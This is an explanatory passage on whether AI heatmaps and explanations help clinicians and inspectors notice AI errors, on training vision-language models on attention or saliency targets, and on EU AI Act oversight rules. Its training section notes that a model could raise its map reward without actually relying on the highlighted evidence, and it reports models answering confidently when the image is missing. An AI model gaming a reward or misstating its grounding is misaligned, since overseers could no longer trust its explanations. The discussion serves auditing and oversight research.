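Heatmaps made little difference. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In every row, the loss when the AI was wrong was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain when it was right. This suggests the explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they recognised its mistakes. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote the explanations to justify a separate classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones.

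In a harder task with 153 primary care physicians, wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students did rely more on the AI. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. People also tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its advice before making their own judgement. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that asking users for their own diagnosis first might reduce this.

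Heatmaps did seem to help in a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without help, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When readers saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

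The session with heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The altered advice also differs from a real error, which comes with a heatmap from the same faulty calculation. If the heatmaps shown with the altered advice still came from the AI's original calculation, they may have contradicted that advice.

In a study cited in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), heatmaps also helped factory inspectors find 93.0% of defects instead of 82.0%, without slowing them down. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), people used highlighted parts of documents to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In both cases, people can directly check what is highlighted, such as a component on a circuit board or a line of text, whereas a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to check.

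Marks on an image may also draw attention away from what the AI has missed. In a *Radiology* study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But when the software wrongly marked normal mammograms, readers correctly judged them normal more often with the software (39%) than without it (21%).

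A smaller study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had mixed results for chest X-rays where the boxes missed the finding. One of its three radiologists was right in 16.7% of these cases with the boxes and 66.7% without them, while the other two did better with the boxes.

Other studies of X-rays give heatmaps and boxes little credit for exposing errors:

- **Deliberately biased advice.** A study of 457 clinicians, described by Michigan Engineering, compared AI advice with and without heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians given biased advice were right 61.7% of the time without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.
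- **Marked regions.** In Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, physicians who saw explanations that marked part of the X-ray were right 92.8% of the time when the AI was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. With explanations that compared the X-ray with other cases, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%.
- **An unreliable AI.** Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed heatmaps and diagnoses to 94 student and qualified radiographers. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. Participants reported less trust in the AI by the end, so seeing heatmaps does not always increase trust.

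Most of these studies used classifiers or detection software, so they are indirect evidence about maps from generative models. They also rarely separate errors that people would have noticed anyway from those they would have missed. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) makes this distinction for vision-language models by recording which hallucinations people recognise under time pressure.

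People who favour using imperfect maps can cite the inspectors and Pesapane's radiologists. Critics note that many wrong answers come with sensible-looking maps, and Chapagai and colleagues conclude that "Model confidence, not saliency, should anchor deployment monitoring." Part of this disagreement is about how people use the maps. A map that is brightest on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray is worth investigating even if the map is unreliable, because someone can remove the label and run the model again. A map that highlights the lung does not justify skipping that kind of test.

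### When the map becomes a training target

Developers can also train a model to produce better maps. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did this with attention, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, explain. For each training question, they made a target map $P$ from the positions of the relevant objects or lines. The loss adds a penalty for attention that differs from the target:

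$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(\ell)}}$$

Here $Q_i^{(\ell)}$ is the share of image attention that the last answer token gives to image token $i$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. $N$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. If the target puts 90% on the dog and 10% on the sofa but a layer splits its attention equally between them, that layer's penalty is 0.37. The penalty is zero when the layer's attention matches the target.

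For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy in percent was:

| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting where lines cross | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Tracing which points a line connects | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Pointing at objects in photographs | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Boxing described objects (RefCOCO validation set) | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

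The gains are real, but in the counting and tracing tasks, the attention loss also gave the model information about where to look that ordinary fine-tuning did not. On the counting task, the relevant image tokens received more attention than the average image token only after this training. This shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model relies on those tokens. The loss also rescales the attention weights on the image to sum to one, so a model could reach the minimum loss while giving the whole image only 1% of its attention.

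Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used a map more closely tied to the answer. It estimates how much each image token directly adds to the logits of the words the model writes, and traces attention from the image through the written reasoning to the answer. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to each question. Each response earned one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third equal to the share of the map's total saliency inside a box that people had drawn around the evidence.

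For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of maps with their brightest point inside the box rose from 24.5% to 38.6%. A comparison model trained without the map reward reached 32.6%, so the reward probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.1% on POPE and from 84.0% to 88.2% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. Accuracy on MMBench, a broader test, fell from 82.8% to 81.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on POPE before and after training.

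One result suggests that training on the map improves more than the map. When Gong and colleagues rewarded only the heat inside the box, with no separate reward for correct answers, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was just 0.6% below that of the full method. But a model may also be able to increase its map reward without relying more on the dog. Gong and colleagues' map counts direct contributions from image tokens, and they acknowledge that it may be less faithful than maps based on gradients or image edits. A model could improve its map by increasing the direct contribution from the dog's tokens, while its answer still depended on information that reached it indirectly from the water bowl. Their main test of faithfulness doesn't rule this out. Deleting the pixels that the map ranked highest had a large effect, but they ran the test on a base model that hadn't been trained with the map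 reward.

Something similar happened with MedGemma, whose maps pointed to the marked findings more often after fine-tuning but matched the occlusion results no better.

An intervention can also be used in training. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) first trains a model to attend to marked image regions. It then masks those regions and finds the words in the response whose probabilities change. A correct response earns an extra reward if the model attends to the image at least twice as much while writing those words as while writing the others. This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 45.5% to 51.3%, while training without these additions raised it to 47.9%.

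Auditors should use evidence that the model's training did not reward. If developers trained the model with masks, auditors could replace a dog in the image with a cat and check whether the answer changes. If developers trained its attention, auditors should not treat better attention maps as confirmation of grounding. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that models that accept a false claim in their own reasoning may already be attending to the right object, and that increasing their attention to the image has limited effect.

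### What developers publish and what EU law requires

Developers' own reports cover some of the outcomes that matter for grounding. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* includes results on HallusionBench and the RefCOCO tests, but neither measures reliance.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a more direct test of whether the model detects that an image is missing. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and GPT-5 still gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the earlier model o3. Asadi and colleagues found a much higher average rate across a group of models that included GPT-5, which suggests that a low rate on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Developers could also publish how often answers change after edits to the relevant object and after equally large edits elsewhere in the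 image, which would provide evidence of whether the model relies on that object.

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Three articles of the 2024 text bear on grounding:

- **Article 13, transparency.** Providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
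- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also requires providers to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
- **Article 86, explanation.** People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

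Article 86 of the Act is narrower than the "right to explanation" for high-risk systems that Ky and colleagues describe. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Software that reads X-rays is usually high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, which does not by itself bring it under Article 86. The explanation also concerns the AI's role in a decision, so it does not necessarily have to include a map of the pixels the AI used.

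Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to Annex III uses and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

None of these articles requires a heatmap or sets a test for grounding. A provider could offer a heatmap to help people interpret the output, but the user studies suggest that some people would follow wrong advice just as often with it. Showing that a heatmap supports oversight would require testing whether the system's users catch more of its errors when they have one.
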